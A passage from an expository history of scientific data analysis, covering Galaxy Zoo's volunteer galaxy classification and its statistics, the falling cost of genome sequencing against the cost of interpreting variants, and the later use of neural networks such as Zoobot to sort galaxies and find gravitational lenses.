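Neural networks had been available since the 1990s. *Galaxy Zoo: Morphological Classification and Citizen Science* (Fortson, Masters and colleagues, 2011) describes an early test in which six experts sorted 830 galaxies into finely divided types, and all six agreed on only 1% of them. A network could match an expert's answers almost as well as another expert. But the networks worked from measurements such as colour, and their biases were hard to predict. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010) gives this as the reason few astronomers adopted the networks.

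### Galaxy Zoo opens

Kevin Schawinski, a graduate student at Oxford, suspected there were many blue ellipticals and decided to look for them by eye. According to the social science textbook *Bit by Bit*, he classified 50,000 Sloan galaxies in seven 12-hour days, or about one every six seconds. At that pace, he could have finished all of the roughly 900,000 galaxies in about four months, but with only one opinion on each and little idea of how often he was wrong.

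Schawinski and Chris Lintott, another Oxford astronomer, decided to ask the public for help. They knew that a project called Stardust@Home had recruited about 20,000 people to look for the tracks of dust grains in material from a space probe. They calculated that if a quarter as many people each classified one galaxy a day, it would take about three years to get five opinions on each of a million galaxies.

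Galaxy Zoo opened on 11 July 2007, the same day as a BBC article about it. Within three hours, its servers could not keep up with the traffic. After 40 hours, volunteers were classifying 60,000 galaxies an hour. In ten days they made about eight million classifications, more than Schawinski and Lintott had hoped for in three years. By April 2008, over 100,000 people had made more than 40 million classifications of 893,212 images, with an average of 38 per galaxy. Schawinski would have needed about 13 years of 12-hour days to do that alone.

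New volunteers read a short tutorial and had to identify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly. They then saw one galaxy at a time and chose from six buttons:

- elliptical
- clockwise spiral
- anticlockwise spiral
- spiral seen edge-on or with no clear direction
- merger
- star or don't know

Kate Land, also at Oxford, wanted the spiral directions to check a claim that spirals in the Sloan survey tended to turn one way. Before she began working with Schawinski and Lintott, she had planned to put a laptop in the physics department's canteen and ask colleagues to classify the spirals.

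### From clicks to a catalogue

The team first removed votes that looked wrong. It rejected all votes from 36 users who had each classified two or more galaxies more than five times, which was very unlikely to happen by chance because the site chose images at random. If anyone else had classified a galaxy twice, only the first vote counted. These two steps removed about 4% of the data.

Next, the team tried giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the others. Everyone started with a weight of 1. The team then calculated a new weight for each volunteer:

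w = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

Here n is the number of galaxies the volunteer had classified, and hᵢ is the total weight of the votes for the volunteer's answer on galaxy i. The team rescaled the weights to average 1, recounted the votes with the new weights, and repeated the process until the weights stopped changing.

Weighting the volunteers' votes made little difference. When the team required 80% agreement and treated all spirals as one class, weighting increased the number of galaxies classified as ellipticals from 184,743 to 208,437 and the number classified as spirals from 97,848 to 101,855. Almost all the galaxies that had met the threshold without weighting kept the same label. Lintott and colleagues point out that the method favors volunteers who agree with each other, even though they can agree on a wrong answer.

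To look for bias, the team showed volunteers some of the galaxies in black and white and some as mirror images. Without colour, the share of votes for ellipticals rose only from 55% to 56%, so volunteers relied little on colour. The mirror images settled Land's question, because if more galaxies really turned anticlockwise, their mirror images should have looked mostly clockwise. Instead, volunteers favoured anticlockwise in both versions, so the preference came from people or from the website. The volunteers also became more careful during the test, and the team had to keep those votes separate from the earlier ones.

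### When the majority is right

Taking a vote works well if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose five volunteers are deciding whether a galaxy is a spiral or an elliptical, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has a probability of

P = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three volunteers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. If five volunteers are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time.

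More votes help further, but only if each volunteer is right more often than wrong:

| Number of volunteers | Majority right if each is right 80% of the time | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% | 25% |
| 39 | 99.999% | 90% | 10% |

A vote among 39 volunteers, about the average for Galaxy Zoo, almost always classifies a fairly easy galaxy correctly but usually misclassifies a misleading one.

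Volunteers' average accuracy of 80% is not enough to determine how accurate their majority vote will be. If everyone classified the same 80% of galaxies correctly and the same 20% incorrectly, the majority would still be right only 80% of the time, no matter how many volunteers took part. A strict agreement rule would not catch the mistakes, because the volunteers would all agree on the galaxies they got wrong.

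*The Second-Generation Guide Star Catalog* (2008) describes a system in which five decision trees voted on whether each object was a star. All five were trained on the same 5,334 labelled examples, so voting could cancel out chance differences between the trees but not errors in the labels.

### Distant spirals that look smooth

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers shared one important but understandable error, which was to classify distant spiral galaxies as ellipticals. A distant galaxy looks small and faint, and the atmosphere blurs its spiral arms until only a smooth patch of light is visible.

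Bamford and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo: the dependence of morphology and colour on environment*, corrected for this statistically. The Sloan survey does not look very far back in time, so they assumed that galaxies of the same true size and brightness should include the same mix of spirals and ellipticals at every distance. If the ratio of ellipticals to spirals was higher among the distant ones, they blamed the blurring:

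corrected ratio = raw ratio × (ratio among similar nearby galaxies / ratio among similar galaxies at this distance)

One galaxy in the catalogue received 18 votes, 11 for elliptical and 7 for spiral, a ratio of about 1.6. The correction divided this ratio by about six, which changed the result from 61% elliptical to 80% spiral, and the catalogue lists the galaxy as a spiral. The new label was based on how similar nearby galaxies look rather than on a clearer view of this one, so it is much more trustworthy as part of a large sample than for this galaxy alone.

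Lintott and colleagues used the correction to estimate how many galaxies would have the wrong label because of this bias, depending on how much agreement astronomers asked for:

| Share of the vote required | Galaxies with the wrong label | Galaxies with no label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 3% | 60% |
| 95% | 0% | 88% |

An astronomer who wants a few definite spirals to observe can use the strictest rule, but it would be a poor way to estimate what share of all galaxies are spirals, because the 88% it leaves out are not a random selection.

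If the mix of galaxies really did change with distance, the correction would also remove some of that change. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) reports that, in a later survey, a correction of this type went too far on the basic question of whether a galaxy was smooth. The paper also reports that the bias affects automatic classification as well as volunteers.

### Comparison with experts

The Galaxy Zoo team compared its results with three sets of classifications by professional astronomers, using only galaxies on which at least 80% of the vote agreed. Of 10,868 galaxies that Schawinski had classified as elliptical in one of these sets, the volunteers called 10,858 elliptical too. But they also called 1,676 other galaxies elliptical. Many of these probably had a faint disc, which an astronomer would take as a reason not to call a galaxy elliptical, but the volunteers' tutorial had not mentioned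 discs.

Three experts had classified the second set, and they identified 92% of the galaxies that volunteers called elliptical as either elliptical or lenticular (disc-shaped but without arms). The claim about spiral directions was based on the third set. Volunteers agreed with that set on 99.6% of the directions, and when the team checked the ten disagreements, the volunteers were right in all of them.

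This is good evidence that volunteers can replace astronomers for this task, but weaker evidence of overall accuracy. The 80% rule left out the harder galaxies, including well over half of Schawinski's original 48,023. The experts also used Sloan images, so they would have missed the same blurred arms.

### Red spirals and blue ellipticals

Schawinski was right to doubt that a galaxy's colour and shape always go together. Fortson and colleagues report that only about 80% of galaxies are either blue spirals or red ellipticals. Bamford's team found that red spirals make up about 16% of bright galaxies in sparsely populated regions and about 28% in moderately crowded ones. Their share falls in the most crowded regions, mainly because those regions have few spirals of any colour.

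This suggests that a galaxy entering a group often stops forming stars long before it loses its spiral shape. Bamford and colleagues ruled out collisions between large galaxies as the main cause, because such a collision would usually destroy the disc. They thought it more likely that the group strips away the surrounding gas from which the galaxy would have made new stars.

The volunteers' work led to results so quickly partly because Sloan had already taken the spectra, which left classification as the bottleneck. Astronomers had distances for 92% of the galaxies in the main sample, so they could work out each one's true brightness and surroundings as soon as they knew its shape. Sloan later added the volunteers' votes to its official database (*The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011)).

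### Hanny's Voorwerp and the Green Peas

The team soon had more e-mail than it could answer, so it set up a forum where volunteers could help each other. Some of the project's best-known discoveries came from the forum.

In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, became the first volunteer to ask about a blue smudge next to the spiral galaxy IC 2497, though others had already seen it. The smudge became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object".

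Astronomers needed several telescopes to explain Hanny's Voorwerp. Spectra showed that it was a huge cloud of gas at the same distance as the galaxy IC 2497, and that something much more energetic than ordinary starlight was making it glow. The obvious source was a quasar at the galaxy's centre, but the centre looked far too dim. Either dust was hiding the quasar, or the quasar had faded since emitting the light that was reaching the cloud. X-rays can pass through a lot of dust, and X-ray observations published in 2010 showed much less radiation than the cloud required. The astronomers concluded that the quasar had faded dramatically within the last 70,000 years or so.

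Volunteers also collected small, round, green galaxies known as Green Peas, at first partly as a joke. Sloan's website let them look up an object's spectrum as well as its picture, and they noticed that the Peas all gave off unusually strong light from oxygen. They taught each other how to recognise one and eventually found more than 250. Carie Cardamone, a graduate student at Yale, then worked with them on a full analysis, which showed that the Peas were small galaxies forming stars extraordinarily fast for their size.

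The Sloan survey had already recorded the spectra astronomers needed to identify the Peas, but someone had to realise that these galaxies were of the same kind. Once people knew what to look for, a computer could search for more.

### Zooniverse and Boyajian's star

In December 2009 the team launched Zooniverse, a website for many projects of this kind. By early 2011 it had eight projects and more than 250,000 users, whose tasks included marking craters on the Moon and copying out old weather records.

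In one project, volunteers looked for computer simulations that resembled real pairs of merging galaxies. They selected about 5% of the simulations, but up to 95% of those were poor matches. The team then added a second stage in which volunteers compared two simulations side by side and chose the better match. This seemed to work much better.

In Planet Hunters, volunteers looked at graphs of stars' brightness from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which observed some 150,000 stars for about four years. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, by about 1% for a planet like Jupiter and a star like the Sun. Kepler's software searched for dips that repeated at regular intervals, as dips caused by a planet do.

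Volunteers noticed unusual dimming in one star, KIC 8462852. It dimmed by about 15% in 2011 and by more than 20% in 2013, in irregular dips that could last for days or weeks and that no planet could cause. Tabetha Boyajian and colleagues, including some of the volunteers, described it in 2015, and people now often call it Boyajian's star. It is also the star whose brightness over the past century Bradley Schaefer measured on Harvard's plates.

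Spectra and sharper images showed a fairly ordinary star, which ruled out some explanations but did not account for the dips. When the star dimmed again in 2017, astronomers were ready with ground-based telescopes. Blue light faded more than red, as it would behind fine dust but not behind a solid object. Astronomers still don't know where the dust comes from.

### The limits of volunteer classification

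Volunteers shared the work very unevenly. The average was about 400 classifications per person, but the most common number was only around 30, while a few people made more than 100,000 each. Each volunteer had at most one vote per galaxy, so even the most active could not decide a galaxy's class alone. But anyone who classified 100,000 galaxies voted on about one in nine of those in the collection, and their habits influenced all of those votes. The pace of work also depended on keeping volunteers interested, and it jumped when the team sent out e-mail newsletters.

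The buttons limited what the votes could show. Lenticular galaxies had no button, so they ended up among both the spirals and the ellipticals. Irregular galaxies did not fit any of the main classes, and two volunteers started their own project to collect them. To learn about details such as the number of spiral arms, astronomers had to show the images to volunteers again. In *Galaxy Zoo 2*, Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) collected more than 16 million of these finer classifications for 304,122 galaxies.

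The number of volunteers is also limited. *Bit by Bit* notes that newer surveys can photograph about 10 billion galaxies, roughly 10,000 times as many as Galaxy Zoo started with. At 60,000 classifications an hour, day and night, collecting 38 votes on each galaxy would take more than 700 years, and collecting five would take 95 years.

Fortson's team therefore expected computers to do most of the sorting in future surveys, with volunteers checking unusual objects and supplying training examples. By 2010, Manda Banerji and colleagues had already used Galaxy Zoo votes to train a neural network that reproduced more than 90% of the volunteers' classifications.

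## DNA sequencing outpaces interpretation, 2001 to 2015

Between 2001 and 2015, the cost of reading a human genome fell by a factor of more than 70,000, while the cost of working out what it meant fell much more slowly. Swapping one DNA letter for another may do nothing or may cause a fatal disease, and the letters themselves don't show which. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, by contrast, needed only a short tutorial, because most nearby spiral galaxies are recognizable by their shape.

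### From fragments to a list of variants

The commonest sequencing machines of the early 2010s produced strings of 75 to 150 letters, known as reads. The number of reads a laboratory needs is

N = c × G / L

where G is the length of the genome, L is the length of a read, and c is the coverage, the average number of times the machine reads each letter. For three billion letters, 150-letter reads and 30-fold coverage, N is 600 million.

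Software can put these reads in order by assembly or by alignment. In assembly, it finds reads whose ends overlap and joins them into longer stretches. The Human Genome Project, which finished the first reference genome in 2003, had to do this, and it first mapped the chromosomes as a framework for the pieces. In alignment, software matches each read to a place in an existing reference. This is much less work, but a read from a repeated stretch of DNA may match several places equally well. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio call the $1,000 genome "the $1000 alignment" because it depends on a reference that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

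Next comes variant calling, in which a program compares the aligned reads with the reference at every position. People have two copies of most chromosomes, so a variant on one copy should appear in about half of the reads. Sequencing errors also cause mismatches. The usual quality score for a letter is

Q = −10 log₁₀ p

where p is the probability that the letter is wrong. A score of 20, the accepted standard for a good letter, means a 1% chance of error.

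Suppose 30 reads cover each position and a program reports a variant whenever at least eight of them differ from the reference. The program would miss about one in 400 of the variants that are on only one copy of a chromosome, and random errors would produce one or two false variants in the whole genome. If it required only five reads, there would be about 35,000 false variants, because it checks three billion positions. This is the same trials factor that affected Rosenfeld's histograms. Real errors are also less random than this example assumes, because they tend to recur in the same difficult stretches of DNA.

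### The price of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) collected cost data from 2001 onwards from several large sequencing centres it funded. It compared these costs with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every two years. The last column of the table shows what a genome would have cost if its price had halved every two years from 2001.

| Date | Estimated cost per genome | Cost if it had followed Moore's law |
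|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $12 million |
| October 2008 | $342,502 | $8 million |
| October 2010 | $29,092 | $4 million |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $3 million |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $720,000 |

Until late 2007, the cost of DNA sequencing fell only slightly faster than the cost of computing. According to NHGRI, sequencing costs suddenly began to fall much faster in January 2008, when the sequencing centres switched to "next-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once.

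The institute worked out its figures from the price of raw sequence:

cost per genome = cost per million letters × 3,000 × coverage

Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a million letters of DNA fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost of sequencing a genome fell only about fivefold, because the new machines' shorter reads required 30-fold coverage instead of sixfold.

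The early cost-per-genome figures are estimates based on work on other species, such as the chicken and the honeybee, because human DNA did not make up most of the centres' output until 2009, as Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain. More importantly, the figures leave out alignment, variant calling and interpretation, so the best-known graph in genomics shows only the cost of recording the data and the first steps of data reduction.

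The cost series ended in 2022 at $525 per genome. Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* reports that Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, reached $200 per genome in 2023.

### Mardis's "dream team"

In 2010, when a genome still cost more than $20,000, Elaine Mardis of Washington University in St. Louis asked whether a $1,000 genome might need a $100,000 analysis. She had just helped to organise a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, where speakers described using whole genomes to find the cause of illness in patients, including a child with a bowel disease, another with almost no immune system, and several people with cancer. Each speaker stressed how quickly the machines now worked, then listed the many people who had analysed the results.

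Molecular and computational biologists processed the data and described what each variant did to its gene. Geneticists and pathologists helped narrow the list to variants that might cause the disease or affect treatment, and someone then had to verify these in the laboratory. Doctors who knew the disease judged whether the answer made sense. Genetic counsellors and research nurses helped explain it to the patient, and computer specialists kept the systems running. Mardis doubted that hospitals could assemble such a "dream team" for every case.

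The $100,000 figure was a provocation, and Mardis gave no calculation for it. She argued that cheaper machines would not reduce the cost of the specialists. She wanted better reference genomes, fuller catalogues of normal human variation, software reliable enough for hospitals and more training for doctors. She also wanted faster laboratory methods for finding out what proteins do, because scientists fully understood the function of relatively few genes.

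### Twelve genomes at Stanford

A 2014 Stanford study, *Clinical Interpretation and Implications of Whole-Genome Sequencing* (Dewey, Grove and colleagues), measured how much expert review a genome required. The researchers sequenced the genomes of 12 adults with no apparent inherited disease, and software picked out between 90 and 127 variants per person for review. The reviewers were three genetic counsellors, three doctors who specialised in data analysis and a molecular pathologist. For each variant, they searched the medical literature, judged the evidence and had a colleague check the result.

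A typical variant took 54 minutes to review, and the slowest took nearly four hours. The median cost per person was $14,815, including about $10,000 for sequencing. The rest covered about 96 hours of review at the team's assumed rate of $50 an hour.

Even then, the reviewers often disagreed. The team measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

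A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two people sorted variants into two equally common classes and agreed on 76% of them, kappa would be (0.76 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.52.

| Question | Who answered | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this variant to cause disease? | Six genetics professionals | 0.52 |
| Should the report include it? | Six genetics professionals | 0.83 |
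| Does this finding call for more tests or a referral? | Five doctors | 0.24 |
| Does this risk score for heart disease or diabetes call for them? | Five doctors | −0.03 |

The first two rows come from only 18 variants, so the exact values are uncertain. The low agreement on the first question is still striking, because the professionals were all experienced and used the same written criteria.

Existing catalogues were little help. The participants had 68 variants that a widely used database listed as disease-causing. The Stanford team considered only eight of these very likely to cause disease, and downgraded 47 to uncertain or lower. Trusting the database would have made the review faster but given healthy people many false warnings of disease.

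Some of the problems arose before interpretation, because the sequencing did not adequately cover 10% to 19% of known disease genes, depending on the machine. When a second company sequenced nine of the participants, the results matched for about 99% of common variants, but it typically confirmed only a third of the insertions and deletions that might cause disease. These are often the most harmful variants, because adding or removing a few letters can garble the rest of a gene.

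One participant benefited greatly. She had a 19-letter deletion in *BRCA1* that sharply increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, although her family history would not have qualified her for a test. After another laboratory confirmed the deletion, she had her ovaries removed and began more intensive breast screening. The other participants mostly received findings of doubtful importance. Each person's report contained two to six possible disease risks. Dewey told the laboratory magazine CLP that using a genome to predict disease was still much harder than using it to diagnose disease, because a diagnosis starts with symptoms to explain.

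Mardis's price was much too high for this kind of work. The Stanford review cost about $4,800 per genome, excluding computing equipment, data storage and any treatment that followed. *A Formative Study of the Implementation of Whole Genome Sequencing*, which describes a programme in Northern Ireland, estimates that the whole process costs £7,050 in a rare-disease case, with interpretation accounting for 15%. But Mardis was right about the direction of change. At Stanford's rate, 96 hours of review would cost 24 times as much as sequencing a genome for $200.

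### From four million variants to a handful

Nobody could spend 54 minutes on each of the millions of variants in a genome, so laboratories first remove those that are unlikely to matter. *Long-read sequencing and de novo assembly of a Chinese genome* gives the numbers for one person, known as HX1:

| Variants remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All differences from the reference | 4,143,999 |
| Found in no more than 1% of people in a large international survey | 421,285 |
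| Missing from dbSNP, a public catalogue of known variants | 136,403 |
| Located in exons, mainly the parts of genes that code for proteins | 422 |

The first filter works because a variant that causes a severe childhood disease is unlikely to be common. The others are riskier, because discarding every variant already in a catalogue can remove known disease variants, and a search limited to protein-coding DNA would have missed the RNU4-2 insertion.

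When a child is sick, geneticists can also use the parents' DNA. If both parents are healthy, the cause may be a variant that is new in the child, or the child may have inherited a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent. *Genetic diagnosis of developmental disorders in the DDD study* describes a British project that used this approach for 1,133 children whom earlier tests had not diagnosed. Each child had about 80,000 variants in the DNA examined, of which around 400 were rare and likely to alter a protein. The team then kept only those that fitted the family's pattern of inheritance and lay in genes already linked to developmental disorders. This gave 27% of the children a diagnosis. For the other 73%, the filters either removed the cause or left no variant that the team could confidently identify as the cause.

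Even a short list of candidates can leave doctors without an answer. In *Sequence to Medical Phenotypes*, Dewey, Grove and colleagues (2015) describe a newborn with a dangerous heart rhythm. Tests of the genes known to cause such problems had found nothing, so the team's software compared the baby's whole genome with those of both parents. After it discarded stretches where the family's results broke the rules of inheritance too often, usually a sign of sequencing or alignment errors, 25 candidates remained.

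The most promising candidate was *ATP2B4*, a gene that helps heart cells pump out calcium. One of the baby's two copies had a variant that cut the protein short. The other had a common variant in a region that may control how active the gene is. To test the second variant, the researchers attached the DNA around it to a gene for a light-producing enzyme and put the combination into human and rat cells. Cells with the rarer form of the variant produced less light, so it probably reduces the gene's activity.

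Dewey and colleagues still could not say whether the two variants together had caused the illness. To find out, they needed other children with the same symptoms and similar variants, not a faster computer. The RNU4-2 team made its case by finding such children.

### What software made cheap

Computers were already doing the early steps quickly by the time of the Stanford study. For the same 12 adults, Dewey and colleagues' software started with about 62,000 rare variants per person in known disease genes, as well as variants that earlier studies had linked to disease. It cut these to roughly 100 in about two hours on one ordinary server. It spent most of that time looking up information about each variant and less than five minutes ranking them. The experts then needed more than 90 hours, so even instant software would have shortened the whole job by only about 2%.

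More data improved the filters. One filter removed variants found in at least a quarter of the 12 participants, since these were presumably harmless or errors of the local equipment. It reduced the typical number of rare variants with a reported link to disease from 147 to 14 per person. Sequencing more healthy people can therefore save reviewers a lot of time, even if nobody interprets their genomes in full.

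The paper *GeneTalk*, which described an early system for sharing expert opinions on variants, argued that the main bottleneck had already moved from producing data to analysing it. It also said that programs for predicting harmful variants gave so many false positives and false negatives that they could rank candidates but not replace experts. These programs have since improved a great deal.

Software has also taken over much of the experts' routine work. In a test by *GeneTerpret*'s developers, four scientists usually needed three to ten hours to filter a family's variants and assess the best candidates against standard criteria, but 15 to 20 minutes with the program. The test measured time, and the program can collect only evidence that already exists. *Efficiency of Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Pediatric Intensive Care Units* describes a laboratory at Rady Children's in California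 where software aligns the reads, finds the variants and ranks them, partly by how well they match the child's symptoms.

Somebody still has to examine the child and record those symptoms properly. In Northern Ireland, patients referred by genetics clinics were almost twice as likely to get a diagnosis as those from other specialities, possibly because the genetics doctors had described their patients in much more detail. The clinics may also see different kinds of patient, but a ranking based on symptoms depends on having the right ones. Laboratory experiments like the one on *ATP2B4* did not become cheap either, and neither did finding more patients with the same rare disease. *Diagnostic implications of pitfalls in causal variant identification*, an analysis of 4,577 families, recommends spending as much on better interpretation as on new sequencing technology.

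### Proteins without a known job

Judging a variant is much easier if scientists know what the affected protein does. UniProt, the main international protein database, has two sections. Experts review every entry in the smaller one, Swiss-Prot, and summarise the research on the protein. Programs write the entries in the larger one, TrEMBL, mostly by comparing new sequences with those of proteins that scientists have studied.

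In January 2026, UniProt had 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 automatic ones, or about 350 automatic entries for each reviewed one (UniProt, 2026). By November, a little over nine months later, the reviewed section had a net gain of 1,446 entries, bringing it to 576,073 (UniProt, 2026). At this pace, reviewing all the automatic entries would take more than 100,000 years.

Nobody intends to review every entry by hand. Many entries describe nearly the same protein in different species, and a program can often safely copy a description from one to another. The size of the automatic, unreviewed section also depends on what UniProt decides to include. UniProt (2025) announced that from 2026 it would mostly limit unreviewed entries to one selected set of proteins per species. Its sequence archive, which has no such limit, holds 979 million sequences.

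Only 21.2% of the expert-reviewed entries have direct experimental evidence that the protein exists. For another 66.9%, curators infer its existence from similar proteins elsewhere. Showing what a protein does requires further evidence.

Even a very small genome can be hard to interpret. In 2016, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California built a bacterial cell with only 473 genes, after removing nearly every gene it could do without. They had designed the entire DNA sequence themselves, but they did not know exactly what 149 of the genes did, almost a third, although the cell died or grew poorly without most of them. Researchers have since worked out the roles of some, mainly through experiments on the cells.

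### The forecast for 2025

In 2015, Stephens and colleagues predicted that laboratories would have sequenced between 100 million and two billion human genomes by 2025. Storing them would take 2 to 40 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). At the time, about 250,000 genomes were finished or in progress, so reaching even 100 million would mean doubling the number every 14 months for ten years.

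The number of human genomes sequenced almost certainly fell far short of the forecast. There is no official count, but UK Biobank, one of the largest research collections, has the whole genomes of about half a million people, and it would take 200 collections of that size to reach the forecast's low end of 100 million. Hospitals and private companies have sequenced many other people, but probably far too few to close the gap. The storage forecast was also too high, because it was based on the same number of genomes, at about 20 gigabytes each. At that rate, UK Biobank's genomes would need around 0.01 exabytes.

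This is partly because the forecast extrapolated from an exceptional period. Stephens and colleagues noted that the amount of sequence data had been doubling every seven months, but the previous decade included the switch to next-generation machines, which helped make sequencing about 900 times cheaper between October 2007 and October 2011. Over the next four years, the price fell only sixfold. From late 2015 to 2022, it fell by a factor of 2.4, which is slower than Moore's law.

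Stephens and colleagues wrote that sequencing hundreds of millions of people would require the cost per genome to fall at least another ten- to a hundredfold from about $1,000. Even the $200 genome of 2023 was only five times cheaper.

"Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?" (2015) also assumed that people would want their genomes sequenced. Its upper estimate was that a quarter of the population in rich countries would have this done, and half that share elsewhere, a pattern it compared with access to the internet. An internet connection is useful immediately, but at Stanford a healthy person's genome took more than 90 hours to review and usually produced a few findings that doctors could not agree how to follow up. It is unclear how much of the shortfall in genomes sequenced, compared with the estimate, was due to price and how much to this lack of useful answers. Cheaper sequencing would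 certainly have attracted more research projects, but most healthy people would still have had little reason to have their genomes sequenced.

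## Automatic sorting of the changing sky, 2012 to 2026

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers had already supplied tens of millions of votes on the shapes of galaxies. This gave astronomers who wanted to automate the sorting of galaxies an advantage over the geneticists at Stanford, who found that most of the "disease-causing" labels in their database were unreliable. But the astronomers lacked a program that could learn from the pictures themselves instead of from measurements such as colour.

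Such programs became practical after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used a convolutional neural network to win a contest in recognising everyday photographs. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called weights, across a picture. Each grid responds strongly to one pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine these patterns into larger shapes. Training sets the weights, so developers no longer have to choose the measurements by hand, as SKICAT's developers did.

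### Learning to predict the vote

From December 2013 to April 2014, the Galaxy Zoo team ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-analysis contests. Entrants received 61,578 images of galaxies along with the volunteers' votes, and had to predict the votes for another 79,975. For each galaxy they predicted 37 numbers, such as the share of volunteers who had seen a bar across the centre. The score was

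error = √( Σ (predicted share − actual share)² / n )

where n is the total number of predictions. Sander Dieleman, a doctoral student at Ghent University, won with an error of 0.075, or about 7.5 percentage points.

A galaxy has no right way up, so Dieleman could train his network on rotated, mirrored and resized copies of each image, which gave it many more examples without any new votes. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) reports that the network matched the volunteers more than 99% of the time on most questions. That figure covers only galaxies on which the volunteers strongly agreed, so it leaves out the hard ones, as the earlier comparison between volunteers and experts did.

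Mike Walmsley and colleagues then developed Zoobot, a set of networks that also take account of how many people voted. If three of five volunteers see a bar, the share is 60%, the same as for 24 of 40, but it is much weaker evidence. Suppose the network predicts that a share q of volunteers will see a bar. The probability that k out of N actually do is

P = C(N, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N. Training adjusts the network to make the real votes as probable as possible. With three votes out of five, a prediction of 60% fits only 1.7 times as well as one of 80%. With 24 out of 40, it fits 66 times as well. The network can therefore learn a little from galaxies with few votes and a lot from those with many. (Zoobot actually predicts a range of values for q, which also shows how sure it is.)

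Walmsley's team also used the network to select which galaxies to send to volunteers. *Probabilistic morphology through Bayesian CNNs and active learning* (Walmsley and colleagues, 2020) found that this could reduce the number of labelled galaxies needed by 35% to 60%, depending on the question.

*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* combined 7.5 million votes with the networks' predictions, which were about 99% accurate when volunteers were confident of the answer. Two years later, *Galaxy Zoo DESI* (Walmsley and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a much larger area of sky.

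| Catalogue | Galaxies | Source of the classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo, 2008 | 893,212 images | Volunteers, with an average of 38 votes per galaxy |
| Galaxy Zoo DECaLS, 2021 | 314,000 | Volunteers and networks |
| Galaxy Zoo DESI, 2023 | 8.67 million | Networks trained on volunteers' votes |

For the largest catalogue, the networks typically predicted the share of votes for each answer to within 5 to 10 percentage points. Volunteers casting 60,000 votes an hour, day and night, would have needed about 230 days to give each of those galaxies 38 votes. But the networks learned to predict volunteers' answers, so they also learned the volunteers' tendency to call distant spirals smooth.

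### Volunteers after the neural networks

Kevin Schawinski, whose eye strain from classifying galaxies had led to Galaxy Zoo, told the science blog Last Word on Nothing in 2017 that machine learning had removed the need for half a million people to click on galaxies. He thought the crowdsourced approach was "probably over", and said future surveys would contain a billion or even a trillion objects.

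He was right about the routine sorting, as Zoobot showed. But a network trained on one telescope's images needs new examples when it is used on another's. For Euclid, a European space telescope launched in 2023, Galaxy Zoo volunteers spent a month classifying images. Walmsley's team used their answers to adapt Zoobot, which then produced a catalogue of 378,000 galaxies.

Volunteers also played a large part in Euclid's search for gravitational lenses. A lens is a massive galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant one into arcs or a ring. Astronomers use lenses to measure the mass of galaxies, including their dark matter, but lenses are rare, and spiral arms or rings of stars can look very similar to lensed arcs and rings.

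In 2025 the Euclid team searched about a million galaxies for strong gravitational lenses, using the telescope's first public data, which covered 63 square degrees, less than half a percent of the planned survey. Five neural networks ranked the images, volunteers on the website Space Warps inspected the promising ones, and experts graded those that remained. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (Walmsley and colleagues, 2025) lists 497 candidates, of which 250 are almost certain and 247 probable.

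*The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (Lines and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best network, an adapted Zoobot, left people a lot of work. Its 1,000 highest-ranked images contained 163 of the lens candidates. To find 406, a person would have had to inspect the top 20,000 images, of which only about one in 50 showed a likely lens. The network still helped by reducing the set from a million images, which nobody would have tried to inspect, to 20,000.

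For the full survey, Lines and colleagues expect the million highest-ranked images to contain about 75,000 likely lenses. A million images is a lot for experts to inspect, but Galaxy Zoo's volunteers classified nearly as many in their first year. Better networks will probably shorten the list, and the volunteers' answers help train them.

People have also continued to volunteer. *Rubin Observatory Update* (Blum, 2026) reports that the observatory's first citizen science project, Rubin Comet Catchers, has drawn about 5,000 volunteers and four million classifications.

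### The path of one alert

Galaxies keep their shapes for millions of years, so volunteers can take a month to classify them with little harm. But a supernova fades within weeks or months, and some of its most informative light comes in the first hours, so sorting has to happen while the telescope is still observing.

The Rubin Observatory's camera photographs a new region of the sky every 40 seconds and sends the image from Chile to California within seconds. Software there subtracts a template it built from earlier images of the same region through the same colour filter. If a star has exploded in a distant galaxy, the subtraction removes most of the galaxy's light and leaves the supernova as a bright spot.

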